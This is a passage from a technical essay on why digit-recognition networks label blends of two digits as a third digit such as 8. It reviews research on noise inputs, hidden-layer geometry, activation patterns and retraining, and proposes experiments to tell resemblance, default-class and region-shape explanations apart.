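Image preparation also matters. Sikar and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from each pixel value and divided the result by 0.5, which turns black into −1 and mid-grey into 0. A black image therefore gives their network a strong input of 784 identical negative numbers. With a uniform mid-grey image, only the biases remain, but that image looks no more like a blank page than static does.

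### What digit networks report for noise

People sometimes say that digit classifiers label an image 8 when it gives no evidence for any digit. The best support comes from Borji and Lin, who fed a million images of random noise to a convolutional network that was 99.2% accurate on MNIST test images. The network labelled most of them 8. They suggest this may be because an 8 shares so much structure with other digits.

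That guess is closer to the resemblance explanation than to the default-class explanation. Noise has some brightness everywhere, including wherever an 8 has strokes, just as a blend of two clock digits can light every bar of an 8. The activations could be large, and the image itself could be raising the logit of 8.

Borji and Lin also averaged the noise images that received each label. People could easily recognize the digit in the averages for 0 to 7. This suggests that the network's labels for those images depended partly on the noise itself, which sometimes contains a faint trace of a digit such as 3 or 5, as well as on the network's biases. When Borji and Lin used the ten averages as templates to classify real test digits, 25.8% of the answers were correct, compared with 10% by chance.

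The average for 8 was different, and the network labelled it 2. This could mean that 8 is a leftover label for noise without a trace of any other digit. But the average could also look unclear for a purely statistical reason. When weighted by the number of images in each label, the differences between the ten averages and the average of all the noise must add up to zero. The average for a label that covers most of the noise can therefore differ only slightly from the overall average.

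Borji and Lin's network labelled a great many separate noise images 8 but their average 2. If they did not rescale the average, it would have been close to a flat image, because averaging removes most of the speckle. The network would then have had no single default, since it gave speckled noise one label and nearly flat noise another.

Classifiers often assign some labels to noise more often than others, but which labels these are varies. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) tested whether an attacker could copy a convolutional network trained on MNIST by sending it 600,000 random black-and-white images. The probability that a pixel was white ranged from 1% to 91%. The network was 99% accurate on real digits, but it classified only 198 of the random images as a 6, about one in 3,000.

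They repeated the test with networks of the same design trained on other sets of small images. For Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, the rarest label was sneaker, given to only 12 of the 600,000 test images. For notMNIST, which contains printed letters, the rarest label was given to 3,950. The training data therefore affect how unevenly a network assigns labels, and a network can almost never use a label that is common in its training set.

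Larger networks that classify photographs can be even more one-sided. Borji and Lin gave a million images of random striped patterns to several networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each put all of them in a single class, while ResNet-152 spread them over 436 classes. The images were much smaller than those the networks had learned from, which may have exaggerated the effect. A network with a default class would give every unfamiliar image the same label, as GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet did, but the counts don't include how confident the networks were.

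3Blue1Brown's online lesson *Analyzing our neural network* provides a direct counterexample to the claim about 8. Its small network, with two hidden layers of 16 units, labels about 96% of new digits correctly, but it confidently reports a 5 when given an image of random noise. The network didn't have to choose a digit, because all ten outputs could have stayed low. This is only one image and one network, but it shows that the tendency to report 8 isn't universal.

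The documented evidence that 8 is a default class therefore comes mainly from one network's response to one kind of noise. There seem to be no published counts of how retrained digit networks label a blank image or the average of all MNIST digits. Google PAIR observed that separately trained networks give different confident answers on inputs unlike the training data, which suggests that the default could change with the random starting weights.

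Noise is also a poor substitute for a blend. If each pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, the image vector has a length of about 16, compared with about 9.4 for a typical digit. A blend's vector is usually shorter than those of the two digits it combines. A network that classifies bright noise as an 8 could classify an image with faint strokes as something else.

### Dimming each parent alone

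The dimming control tests whether faintness alone can produce the third digit. The experimenter multiplies every pixel of one parent by a number a below 1, without adding the other parent, and records the label. Dimming doesn't change a digit's shape, so a half-bright 5 still looks like a 5 to people. If the network labels it an 8, the third digit can appear without blending and without any resemblance to an 8.

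How far to dim the parent depends on what the control is meant to match. If the parents have equal length and the cosine similarity between them is c, the length of the blend relative to a parent is

√((1−t)² + t² + 2t(1−t)c)

For images that don't overlap, c is 0, which gives the midpoint length of 71% mentioned in the theory section. Each parent's strokes are at only 50% of their brightness there, but the blend's length is higher because both sets of strokes contribute to it.

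| Position t | Blend's length, no overlap | Blend's length, c = 0.4 | Brightness of the first parent's strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 79% | 88% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 72% | 84% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 84% | 50% |

Dimming to 71% alone can miss a real default. In the flat-score example of the theory section, the constant score of 3 for 8 could be a bias, or it could come from strokes that both parents share with an 8. Suppose that the network has no hidden layers, black pixels count as zero and the biases of 5 and 7 are zero. The two versions then respond differently to dimming:

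| Input | Logit of 5 | Logit of 7 | Logit of 8 if it is a bias | Logit of 8 if it comes from strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 at full brightness | 6 | −4 | 3 | 3 |
| The 5 at 71% | 4.2 | −2.8 | 3 | 2.1 |
| The 5 at 40% | 2.4 | −1.6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Equal blend of the 5 and the 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both versions classify the blend as an 8. The version with the bias also classifies the 5 alone as an 8 once the 5 is dimmed below 50% brightness, but the version with shared strokes never does, because dimming weakens the evidence for 8 and 5 in the same proportion. At 71% brightness, both versions still classify the 5 as a 5, so an experimenter who dimmed it only enough to match the blend's length would wrongly rule out the bias.

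The blend produces an 8 sooner than dimming does because the strokes of the 7 are evidence against 5, while dimming only removes evidence for 5. A parent could therefore keep its label at half brightness even if the classifier has a default class, so it makes sense to continue dimming until the image is black. Every such series ends in the same black image, so the label of that image is the label every digit ends with as it fades.

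Dimming an image can change a ReLU network's label only if the network has biases or normalization layers. Without them, and with black pixels encoded as zero, multiplying every pixel by a positive number a also multiplies every logit by a. The logits stay in the same order, so the label doesn't change, but the gaps between them shrink, so confidence falls. For example, if the network gives one digit a probability of 99% and the other nine are equally likely, halving the brightness lowers that 99% to about 77%.

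A network trained without biases allows a stricter test. If it still reports an 8 between a 5 and a 7, a built-in default can't be the reason, since the network has no constant terms to produce one. The result would apply only to that network, though, because training without biases may also change the decision regions.

Kang and colleagues describe another way to control the default. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As they added noise to photographs of cars, the network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. A digit network trained this way should abstain on blends that give it little evidence. If it predicted a high reward for 8 instead, it would be responding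 to something in the image.

Instead of dimming the blend, we can brighten it. Doubling the pixel values of an equal blend, capped at white where the parents overlap, restores both digits to their original brightness. If the network still reports an 8, faint strokes are not the cause, although the crossed strokes could still be unfamiliar enough to weaken the activations.

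## What hidden layers show along the path

Dimming or brightening a blend of two digits changes the input, but the experimenter still sees only the network's output. The hidden activations, which lie between the input and the output, may show how the network arrived at a third digit.

The right test depends on what it means for the network to represent the blend as an 8. If it means that the 8 can be decoded, a simple classifier applied to an earlier layer's activations should detect an 8 in these blends but not in similar blends that the network labels as one of the two original digits. If it means that the blend resembles an 8 inside the network, the blend's activations should be about as close to those of real 8s as real 8s are to one another. If it means that the features of an 8 cause the label, weakening those features inside the network should lower its score for 8.

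### How fast the activations change

Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot and Jean-Pierre Nadal, who study categorical perception, made the most detailed measurements along paths between digits. Psychologists first found this effect in speech, where people distinguish a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they distinguish two different "ba" sounds, even when the physical difference is equally large.

In *Categorical Perception*, the two researchers looked for a similar effect in a digit network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They generated a path of 16 images from a 4 to a 9 and recorded the activations for each image. They then measured the cosine distance between neighbouring images, which for activations a and b is

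1 − (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is zero if all the units keep the same proportions to one another. Before training, the steps along the path were all similar in size. After training on all ten digits, the largest steps came where the label changed from 4 to 9, and the second hidden layer separated the two digits more sharply than the first.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2023), in *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning*, repeated the measurement with neural Fisher information, F(x). It measures how precisely an image's position x on the path could be estimated from the activations if they were slightly noisy. The variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than 1/F(x), so a higher F(x) allows a more precise estimate.

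In their digit network, the noise in the last hidden layer has variance σ²f(x) for a unit with activation f(x), where σ is 0.1. The unit then contributes approximately

f′(x)² / (σ² f(x))

to the Fisher information, where f′(x) is the rate at which its activation changes along the path. The layer's total is the sum over its units. Fisher information is therefore roughly the squared speed of the activations, measured against the noise.

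Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) give the full account in *Category learning in deep neural networks*. They used a path of 31 images from a 4 to a 9 and averaged the results over ten training runs. After training, the Fisher information of the last hidden layer peaked at the boundary between the two digits. The cosine distance followed almost the same curve, apart from scale. They found the same pattern on a path from a 1 to a 7 and in a network with four hidden layers.

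They also plotted the activations of 20 individual units in the last hidden layer. Many changed smoothly along the path, most steeply roughly where the label changed, while some stayed inactive. The same kind of plot could help explain a third digit, such as an 8 reported between a 5 and a 7. If units that normally respond to 8s become active in the middle of the path, the blend shares some features with real 8s. If the units for 5 and 7 become less active and no others become active, the 8 is more likely to come from a bias.

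Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also explain why training should produce such a peak. In a wide network with little noise, the information about the category that the noise destroys is approximately

½ ∫ (F_cat(x) / F_code(x)) P(x) dx

Here F_code is the neural Fisher information, P(x) is how common images at position x are, and F_cat measures how quickly the category probabilities change. The loss stays small only if F_code is large where F_cat is large, which is near a boundary. Far from a boundary, mixing up two neighbouring images does no harm because both are 4s.

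The effect grows stronger with depth. *Categorical Perception* reports that all three hidden layers of another digit network had a peak at the boundary, with stronger peaks in the deeper layers. In a convolutional digit network, the first layer separated the digits no better than an untrained network did. On paths between photographs of dogs and cats, the largest step in the first layers came where an animal's tongue appeared, whereas the last hidden layer responded almost only to the change between dog and cat.

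The early layers of a digit network may likewise respond to changes in the strokes without encoding evidence for any digit. We would then have to look for an internal representation of an 8 in the later layers, where it is harder to distinguish from the output label.

### What a third digit should add

These experiments don't cover third digits, partly because the researchers excluded paths that crossed one, which they considered unsuitable for their purpose. To compare three layers, they generated 4,500 paths between different digits and kept only those where the two parent digits together had more than 95% of the probability at each of the path's 50 images.

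If a network labels an image as a third digit, the two parents can have at most two thirds of the probability. The filter removed paths on which other digits together reached 5%, so it removed every path with a third label at a tested image. It kept 1,650 paths and discarded 2,850, so at most 63% of the original paths had a third label at a tested image. The true share could be far lower, because the filter also removed paths on which other digits reached 5% without changing the label, and paths whose boundary was too close to one end. The discarded paths would be a good place to look for third digits.

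We can still work out what the theory predicts for such a path. If the probabilities come from softmax, F_cat along the path is

F_cat = p₀(o₀′ − m)² + p₁(o₁′ − m)² + … + p₉(o₉′ − m)²

where oₖ′ is the slope of the logit of digit k, and m is the average slope, weighted by the probabilities. This is the variance of the slopes. It is large when two digits with different slopes are both likely, and small when one digit has nearly all the probability. A path labelled 5, 8, 7 should therefore have two peaks, near the two changes of label, with a flatter stretch between them where the network reports 8.

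The table gives F_cat for the flat-score example from the theory section, in which the logit of 8 stays at 3 while the logits of 5 and 7 cross. The second half of the path mirrors the first.

| t | 8 too low to matter | 8 at 3 | 8 at 3, then all logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20.2 | 42.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 26.8 | 100.1 |
| 0.4 | 42.0 | 24.4 | 43.0 |
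| 0.5 | 100.0 | 21.3 | 14.1 |

Without the 8, there is a single peak at the midpoint. With the 8, there are two peaks, near t = 0.3 and t = 0.7, but the dip between them is shallow, from about 27 to 21, and in a real measurement they could easily be mistaken for one broad hump. Doubling the logits makes the network more confident in the 8 and the dip obvious. Two clear peaks should therefore appear only when the network is very confident in the third digit.

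Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, and it may not hold everywhere. The calculation uses the network's own probabilities, whereas the theory concerns the true probabilities of the categories. The theory also weights each position by how common such images are, so it constrains pixel blends only weakly, because they hardly ever occur in the data. It applies better to generated paths that stay close to real handwriting.

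Where the path crosses the region for 8 also matters. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a small network on three overlapping clusters of points in a plane. Near an ordinary boundary, its activations were sensitive mainly to movement across the boundary. Where all three clusters overlapped, they were also sensitive to sideways movement. A path that only cuts a corner of the region for 8 would stay close to a point where three regions meet and might have no flat stretch.

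A third digit can appear even without a peak. If the last hidden layer's activations move in a straight line at constant speed, the logits change linearly, and linear logits can produce a third digit. The label then changes twice although nothing unusual happens in the hidden layer, which would suggest that the 8 comes from the output weights and biases.

Two peaks in speed would not be conclusive either, because the activations could slow down among those of real 8s or in an empty area that the network labels 8.

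Cosine distance also ignores the length of the activation vector. If the activations for a 5 shrink without changing their proportions, the distance between neighbouring images is zero, yet a bias can still change the label to an 8. The measure would therefore miss the change that the default-class explanation predicts. *Categorical Perception* suggests trying measures that take the size of the activations into account, which would be essential for studying third digits.

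### Comparing a blend with a digit's activation pattern

To tell whether a blend's activations resemble those of real 8s, we need a description of what the activations of real 8s have in common. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) used a simple one in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, based on which ReLU units are on or off. They wanted to prove that a network correctly classifies whole sets of images, including untested ones.

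The pattern for 8 comes from running all the training 8s through the network and counting how often each hidden unit switches on. Given a chosen threshold δ between 0.5 and 1, a unit must be on if it is on for at least a share δ of the 8s, and off if it is off for at least that share. Any other unit can be in either state. An image follows the pattern if its hidden units meet all these requirements.

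Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six units. Five units each have the same state for all ten points of one class, while the sixth is off for eight points and on for two. With δ = 1, the pattern leaves the sixth unit free, so all ten points match it. Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter. With δ = 0.8, the sixth unit must be off, so only eight points match.

The method was applied to fully connected digit networks with 256 units per layer. The table shows how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images followed the patterns. The last column totals the cases in which an image followed another digit's pattern.

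| Threshold δ | 8s that followed the pattern for 8 (of 974) | Other digits that followed the pattern for 8 | Images that followed their own digit's pattern | Cases of following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 941 | 22 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 696 | 3 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 192 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 44 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

For some test images, the hidden units were in states typical of a digit other than the official label, and the network gave the image that other label. For example, it classified an image labeled 1 and another labeled 3 as 8s. These errors were therefore not confined to the last layer.

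But Geng and colleagues print examples of these images and argue that many of them do look like the digit the network chose, and that the official labels are often wrong. The examples therefore fit the resemblance explanation well, and they don't show that an image can follow the pattern for 8 while looking like something else. Geng and colleagues also picked the examples for interest, not at random.

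The same check would work on blends. An experimenter would compute the pattern for 8 from real 8s and then record whether each blend follows it. On a pixel blend, the experimenter can check the whole path at once, because the units' states change only at the switching points that Sotoudeh and Thakur's method finds exactly. This would give the intervals of t on which the blend follows the pattern, to compare with the stretch that the network labels 8.

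A blend that doesn't follow the pattern for 8 can still be as much like an 8 as many real ones, since 29% of the real test 8s don't follow it either at δ = 0.99. Comparing rates is more useful. If 60% of the blends labelled 8 follow the pattern but only 1% of the blends that keep a parent's label do, the third digit is likely to involve the same hidden units as a real 8.

### Why a match is weaker than proof

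At δ = 1, the patterns are loose enough that Geng and colleagues could construct inputs that followed the patterns of any two digits at once, such as 8 and 5. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input can follow two patterns.

Part of the reason is that the patterns share many units. At δ = 1, about 96% of the units in the pattern for 8 were also in the pattern of one other digit. At δ = 0.99, the largest such overlap was 88%. A match with a pattern may therefore depend largely on whether the image contains handwriting, as every blend does.

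An input can follow even a strict pattern without looking like a digit. Geng and colleagues proved that every possible input that follows the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99 gets the label 1. This includes any static that follows the pattern, so a match at this level guarantees the label but not that a person would see a 1.

On–off patterns also ignore how strongly the units respond. In a ReLU network without biases, and with black pixels encoded as zero, dimming an image doesn't switch any unit on or off, so a barely visible 8 has the same pattern as a bright one. With biases, some units switch as the image fades, and the states approach those for a black image. It would therefore make sense to compare a blend's pattern with that of a black image too. If the blend's pattern is closer to the black image's than to the pattern for 8, the label is probably a default.

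Comparing exact activations would be stricter, but different images can share those too. In a network whose first hidden layer has 256 units, the 784 pixels affect the result only through 256 weighted sums. We can therefore change an image in at least 528 independent directions without altering any hidden activation, as long as each pixel stays within its allowed brightness range.

Model metamers are images that look different but produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer. Researchers make one by starting from noise and adjusting its pixels until its activations match those of a real image, such as an 8. If people can see an 8 in the result, the layer has kept much of what makes the original look like an 8. If the result looks like static, the layer's activations can lead to the label "8" without any visible shape in the image.

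Metamers of real 8s would show how much weight to give a match between a blend's activations and those of an 8. If the metamers of 8s at some layer are unrecognizable, a blend that matches an 8 at that layer might not look like one, and people would still need to judge the blend.

### The space between classes

A blend may also end up in a region with no real digits. *Manifold Mixup* presents evidence that ordinary networks are confident in such regions too. It used the two-dimensional spiral mentioned earlier and a network whose middle layer had only two units, so that every possible pair of hidden activations could be plotted. The network made very confident predictions throughout the plot, even at points far from any training example.

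If the same holds for digits, a blend can receive a confident 8 without being close to the 8s in a hidden layer, as long as it falls in the part of the empty space that the network assigns to 8. The paper reports that modern networks classify most of their hidden space with high confidence, but the plot shows only two units, and a layer with 256 may behave differently.

For each batch of training examples, Manifold Mixup picks a layer at random, mixes the activations of two images at that layer, and trains the network to predict the same mixture of their labels. On the spiral dataset, this produced broad areas of low confidence between the classes.

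The Manifold Mixup paper also reports how widely each class spreads in the first hidden layer of MNIST networks. Each class's activations were split into independent directions, and the spread was summed over all but the direction with the most. The total was 78.7 for ordinary training, 66.9 for training on pixel blends and 41.0 for Manifold Mixup. Digits therefore occupy less of the hidden space in networks trained with Manifold Mixup, so low confidence in the empty part matters more.

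This training penalizes the classifier for reporting an 8 when it is given a mixture of the hidden activations of a 5 and a 7. The classifier may still report an 8 for a pixel blend of the two images, because the blend's hidden activations need not be a mixture of theirs.

In *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, Gu and Borovykh (2023) studied a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, using 25 pairs of images with the same label. For each pair, they drew a straight line between the two images, another between their activations in the first hidden layer, and a third between their activations in the last hidden layer. They fed the points on the hidden-layer lines through the rest of the network.

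| Where the straight line ran | Pairs whose line kept the label (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Pixel space | 19 |
| First hidden layer | 14 |
| Last hidden layer | 25 |

Whenever the straight line between a pair left the class, they found a curved path that stayed in it. They did this by moving the line's points to lower the classification loss, while simulated springs kept the points evenly spaced. The stretches outside the class therefore lay close to paths inside it. They also used a separate network to turn the hidden activations back into pictures, and the pictures from misclassified points looked much like those from correctly classified ones.

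The result for the last layer is not very informative. If only the linear output step follows that layer, as in the standard version of this network, two points with the same label can't have another label between them, so the count had to be 25. The difference between 19 and 14 is also too small to show much with so few pairs. The two images in each pair always shared a label, so the study has no cases like an 8 between a 5 and a 7.

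The method could still help explain why the 8 appears between a 5 and a 7. An experimenter could mix the two images' activations at each layer in turn and check whether the 8 appears. If it appears on the straight line between them in the last hidden layer, the output weights and biases are enough to produce it from those activations. If it appears only when the pixels are mixed, the bend that the hidden layers add to the path is responsible. The layer at which the 8 disappears would show roughly where the bend arises.

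### Reading a digit from an earlier layer

Researchers usually use a linear probe, a classifier without hidden layers, to test whether something is decodable. They run real digits through the network, collect the activations from one layer, and train the probe to predict the digit from them, without changing the network.

But a standard probe also has to output one of ten digits, and it has its own weights and biases, trained only on real digits. When a blend produces weak or unusual activations, the probe can fall back on a default or extrapolate, just as the network does. In that case, an 8 from the probe would itself need explaining, so it wouldn't explain why the network reports an 8.

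This is especially likely at the last hidden layer, where the probe does almost the same job as the network's own output step.

Probes on earlier layers need a baseline, because digits are easy to classify even without a network. The logistic regression that Wei and colleagues tested, which is in effect a probe on the raw pixels, was 92.7% accurate. If a probe on the pixels classifies a blend as 8, finding the 8 in the first hidden layer adds little. It would be more interesting if probes classified a blend as 5 or 7 in the pixels and early layers but as 8 from some later layer onwards, because the 8 would then come from the network's processing.

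Ten separate yes-or-no probes, one for each digit, would be better than a single probe limited to one digit, because they could detect both a 5 and a 7, or no digit at all. If the probes for 5 and 7 both respond strongly while the network outputs 8, the hidden layer still represents both digits and the output step has failed to use that information. But separate yes-or-no outputs don't fully solve the problem, since the networks that Golan and colleagues tested also had them and still detected digits in meaningless images.

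The probes' training data, or at least their test data, should therefore include some blends. A natural comparison is between blends of the same parents that the network labels 8 and those it labels 5 or 7. If the probe for 8 responds equally often to both groups, it isn't detecting whatever makes the network report an 8.

### Switching off the features of an 8

To find out whether the network uses the information a probe can read from its activations, an experimenter has to change those activations and check whether the label changes.

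The first step is to find the units that the network uses to recognize real 8s. In the last hidden layer, a unit with activation h and output weights w₈ and w₅ adds (w₈ − w₅)h to the difference between the logits of 8 and 5, so we can average this contribution over many real 8s and rank the units by it. In earlier layers, we can suppress one unit at a time and measure how far the logit of 8 falls. We should then check the choice of units on a second set of real 8s. Suppressing the chosen units should make the network worse at recognizing 8s without affecting how well it recognizes most other digits.

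The next step is to suppress the same units on a blend that the network labels 8. Suppose the logits at the midpoint are 3 for 8 and 1 for each parent, as in the flat-score example, and that suppression affects only the logit of 8. The outcome depends on where those 3 points come from:

| Source of the logit of 8 | Logit of 8 after suppression | Lead of 8 over the parents | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
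| Features of an 8 | 0 | −1 | 5 or 7 |
| A bias | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Half from each | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

In the last case, the label stays the same even though the features supplied half of the score. The experimenter should therefore measure how much the 8's lead changes, not only whether the 8 disappears.

Suppressing units can disturb a network in ways unrelated to an 8, so as a control the experimenter also suppresses randomly chosen units, matched for number, layer and activity on the blend. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range of changes to expect by chance. The features of an 8 matter only if suppressing them reduces the lead by clearly more than this range.

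The experimenter must also choose how to suppress a unit. Setting its activation to zero is simple, but can push the network towards its default class. If that default is 8, removing the features of an 8 could still leave 8 as the answer, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the features played no part. Replacing the activation with its average over all ten digits disturbs the network less, as does suppressing only a few units at a time.

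No one seems to have published tests of this kind on blends of two digits. The closest work is Borji and Lin's experiment with the output biases, but they didn't test which features real 8s and blends share.

If the crossed strokes of a blended 5 and 7 activate a unit that normally detects the crossing in the middle of an 8, the network is using its usual evidence for an 8. This would support the strongest sense of the claim that the network represents the blend as an 8, even though people would still see two overlapping digits.

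Besides suppressing the units for 8 on the blend, an experimenter can copy their activations from the blend into the network while it processes the original 5. If the label changes to 8, and copying activations from the same number of matched random units doesn't change it to 8, then the units for 8 are enough to change that 5's label without the rest of the blend.

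## Which experiments can separate the explanations

Suppressing hidden units takes access to the network and a good deal of work, but the outputs along a path aren't enough to explain a third digit. Two made-up networks show why. Network D is the flat-score example from the theory section, in which the logit of 5 is 6−10t, the logit of 7 is −4+10t and the logit of 8 is always 3. Network R adds the smaller of 10t and 10−10t to all three logits.

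| t | D: logits of 5, 7 and 8 | R: logits of 5, 7 and 8 | Probability of 8 in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, −4, 3 | 6, −4, 3 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 3.5, −1.5, 3 | 6, 1, 5.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1, 1, 3 | 6, 6, 8 | 79% |
| 0.75 | −1.5, 3.5, 3 | 1, 6, 5.5 | 38% |
| 1 | −4, 6, 3 | −4, 6, 3 | 5% |

The probabilities agree because R adds the same amount to each logit at any given t. In D, 8 looks like a default, since its score never changes and it wins only because the parents' scores drop. In R, the stronger parent's score stays at 6 throughout while the score for 8 rises from 3 to 8, as if evidence for an 8 were building up.

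One possible remedy is to compare 8 with the seven digits that aren't involved in the path. Suppose their logits stay at −5 in both networks. In D, 8 leads them by 8 throughout, while in R its lead grows from 8 to 13 at the midpoint. The experimenter has to read the logits to see this, because the probabilities hardly differ. At the midpoint, the seven digits together get about 0.2% in D and 0.001% in R.

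This comparison assumes that the other seven digits are a neutral baseline. Suppose that in another network the logit for 8 stays at 3, as in D, but the crossed strokes lower the logits for the other seven digits from −5 to −10 at the midpoint. The lead of 8 over them again grows to 13. At each t, this network's ten logits all differ from R's by the same amount, so the two networks give identical outputs. A bias can also produce a growing lead. If 8 has a built-in lead of 13 and the strokes of a clear 5 reduce that lead by 5 logits, the lead grows as those strokes fade.

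If R had raised all ten logits instead of three, its outputs would match D's exactly. We could then turn one network into the other by adding the same list of numbers to every digit's output weights, which changes no prediction. Whether the score for 8 rises therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent sets of weights the network has. To learn more, an experimenter has to look at other images and other networks, or change something in the network.

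### What each explanation predicts

The table sets seven tests against the three explanations. The last column covers the narrower geometric claim, which excludes both resemblance and a default.

| Test | The blend resembles the third digit | The third digit is a default | Region shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many parent pairs | The third digit depends on how the strokes combine | One digit appears between most pairs, whatever their strokes | Various digits appear, with no clear pattern |
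| Several random seeds and architectures | A given path keeps its third digit | Each network has its own favourite, which may change | The third digit often changes or disappears |
| Unrelated inputs, such as black images and letters | The third digit appears only if its strokes do | The same digit appears | No link with the labels of the blends |
| Generated path between the same parents | The third digit appears where the generator draws one | It becomes rarer, because the strokes are clear | It may appear or not |
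| Small sideways steps off the path | The label lasts until the shape is spoiled | The label lasts in nearly every direction | A short step often brings back a parent's label |
| Human labels | People see the third digit more often than in similar blends | People see two digits or none | People see two digits or none |
| Suppression of the third digit's features | Its lead shrinks far more than with random units | Its lead hardly changes | Its lead may shrink or not |

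No single experiment in the table separates all three explanations. Human labels test for resemblance but don't distinguish a default from an accident of region shape. Giving the classifier unrelated inputs is the most direct test of a default. The best test for an accident is retraining with a different random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training images.

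Networks trained from different seeds should be compared path by path, because totals can hide differences between them. *Neural Expansion* reports how often a fully connected network kept one label along lines between images of the same digit. Before training, the share ranged from 13% to nearly 100%, depending on the run. After training with five seeds, it was between 88.8% and 89.0%. But two networks that each change label on 11% of the lines could do so on almost entirely different lines. Similarly, two networks could report third digits equally often but on different lines.

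The result of the sideways test depends heavily on the choice of direction. The fully connected network in *Neural Expansion* had 512 units in its last hidden layer, so at any image at least 272 of the 784 independent pixel directions have no immediate effect on those units. On average, about a third of a random step's squared length lies in these directions. Between the first and the fiftieth round of training, the average distance to a change of label grew from about 7 to 11.5, but the distance shrank along the directions to which the network was most sensitive. A stretch labelled 8 could therefore look wide in twenty random directions even if a boundary lay close by in another.

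One sensible option is to add a step in the direction that lowers 8's lead fastest. Another is to adapt the method that Fawzi and colleagues used to keep a path inside one class. They took a point between two images, moved it into the class if necessary, and repeated this on each half of the path. For a path from a 5 to a 7, the experimenter would move any point labelled 8 until the classifier labelled it 5 or 7. If tiny moves are enough, the original path passed only just inside the edge of the region for 8.

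A generator can draw a third digit itself, so the generated-path test in the table is useful mainly when the classifier stops reporting a third digit and people see only the two original digits. In that case, faint or crossed strokes are the likely cause of the third-digit reports.

### Removing the third digit and retraining

An experimenter can also change what the network learns. If a network reports 8 for images between a 5 and a 7, the simplest change is to delete every 8 from the training data and retrain on the other nine digits. The retrained network must then label those images as some other digit, but which digit replaces the 8 may not be enough to tell the explanations apart.

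A small example from *Deep Unlearning* (2023) shows why that can mislead. It has four classes of points in a plane, centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. The trained network was 95.6% accurate on new points, about as good as any classifier could be. When retrained without the class at (1, 1), the network assigned that class's former region to the nearest remaining classes.

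A straight path in that plane runs from (−0.8, 1.2), an ordinary member of the upper left class, to (1.2, −0.8), an ordinary member of the lower right class. An ideal classifier picks the nearest centre, so it reports the class at (1, 1) from t = 0.4 to t = 0.6. That class is not a default, because the four classes are equally common and symmetrically placed. The midpoint of the path doesn't strongly resemble the class either, although about 8% of the class's own points lie further from its centre. If the class is removed, the two parent classes split the stretch at t = 0.5. The same split would occur in network D if 8 were a default and its score disappeared, so that result wouldn't separate the explanations.

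However, deleting a class's score can give different results from retraining the network without that class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) compared the two in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, a study of how to make a network forget a class. They took the original network's probabilities, dropped the class and rescaled the rest to add up to one. On CIFAR-10 photographs, networks retrained without automobiles favoured "truck" for pictures of automobiles much more strongly than the rescaled probabilities did.

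They also retrained three MNIST networks without 8s. For each remaining digit, they built a simple test that recognized real examples using only that digit's logit. The test for 3 accepted 74.6% of the 8s, more than any other test. This suggests that 3 is the closest substitute for 8, but it isn't the share of 8s that the networks labelled 3, because an 8 can have a logit typical of a 3 and a higher logit for another digit. When the network that Sikar and colleagues trained on all ten digits misclassified an 8, it usually labelled it 0, 6 or 9. A network's second choice for 8s may therefore be a poor predictor of how 8s are labelled after retraining without them.

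Comparing the labels that retrained networks give the blends and real 8s is more useful. If the networks label most real 8s as 3, the resemblance explanation predicts that they will also label as 3 the stretches of the blends previously labeled 8. But they might also do this because 3 is the new default. Testing a black image, faded parent digits and other blends of the same digits would show whether the networks report 3 for those too. If the real 8s become 3s and the blends get their parents' labels, the resemblance explanation looks weaker, though this might also happen if a blend only faintly resembled an 8.

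### Changing the class frequencies

Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar images drift towards the class frequencies of the training data, so changing those frequencies should change the classifier's default prediction. An experimenter could make 8s rarer in the training data and see whether the classifier stops reporting 8 for blended images.

Making 8s rarer makes a classifier less likely to report an 8 under every explanation, so the third digit's disappearance would not separate them. An ideal classifier multiplies the evidence for a digit by how common that digit is. If 8s become ten times rarer relative to the other digits, the logit of 8 falls by ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image. At the midpoint, it drops from 3 to 0.7 in network D, where the parents are at 1, and from 8 to 5.7 in network R, where the parents are at 6. The third digit disappears in both networks.

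Class imbalance also affects how networks classify real digits. *Neural Expansion* includes a version of MNIST in which the most common digit has 78.6 times as many images as the rarest. The network disproportionately labelled test images of rare digits as more common ones, and the common digits' regions covered more of the input space. Under the ideal rule, a ratio of 78.6 raises the most common digit's logit by 4.4 relative to the rarest digit's. The network also has fewer ways of drawing the rare digit to learn from, so the imbalance could weaken that digit's features as well as its bias.

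It would be better to leave the 8s alone and raise the effective frequency of an unrelated digit, such as 2, by giving errors on 2s more weight in the training loss. The training images stay the same. If the network's labels for both black images and the blends change from 8 to 2, the third digit behaves like a default. If only the label for black images changes, something in the blends favours 8.

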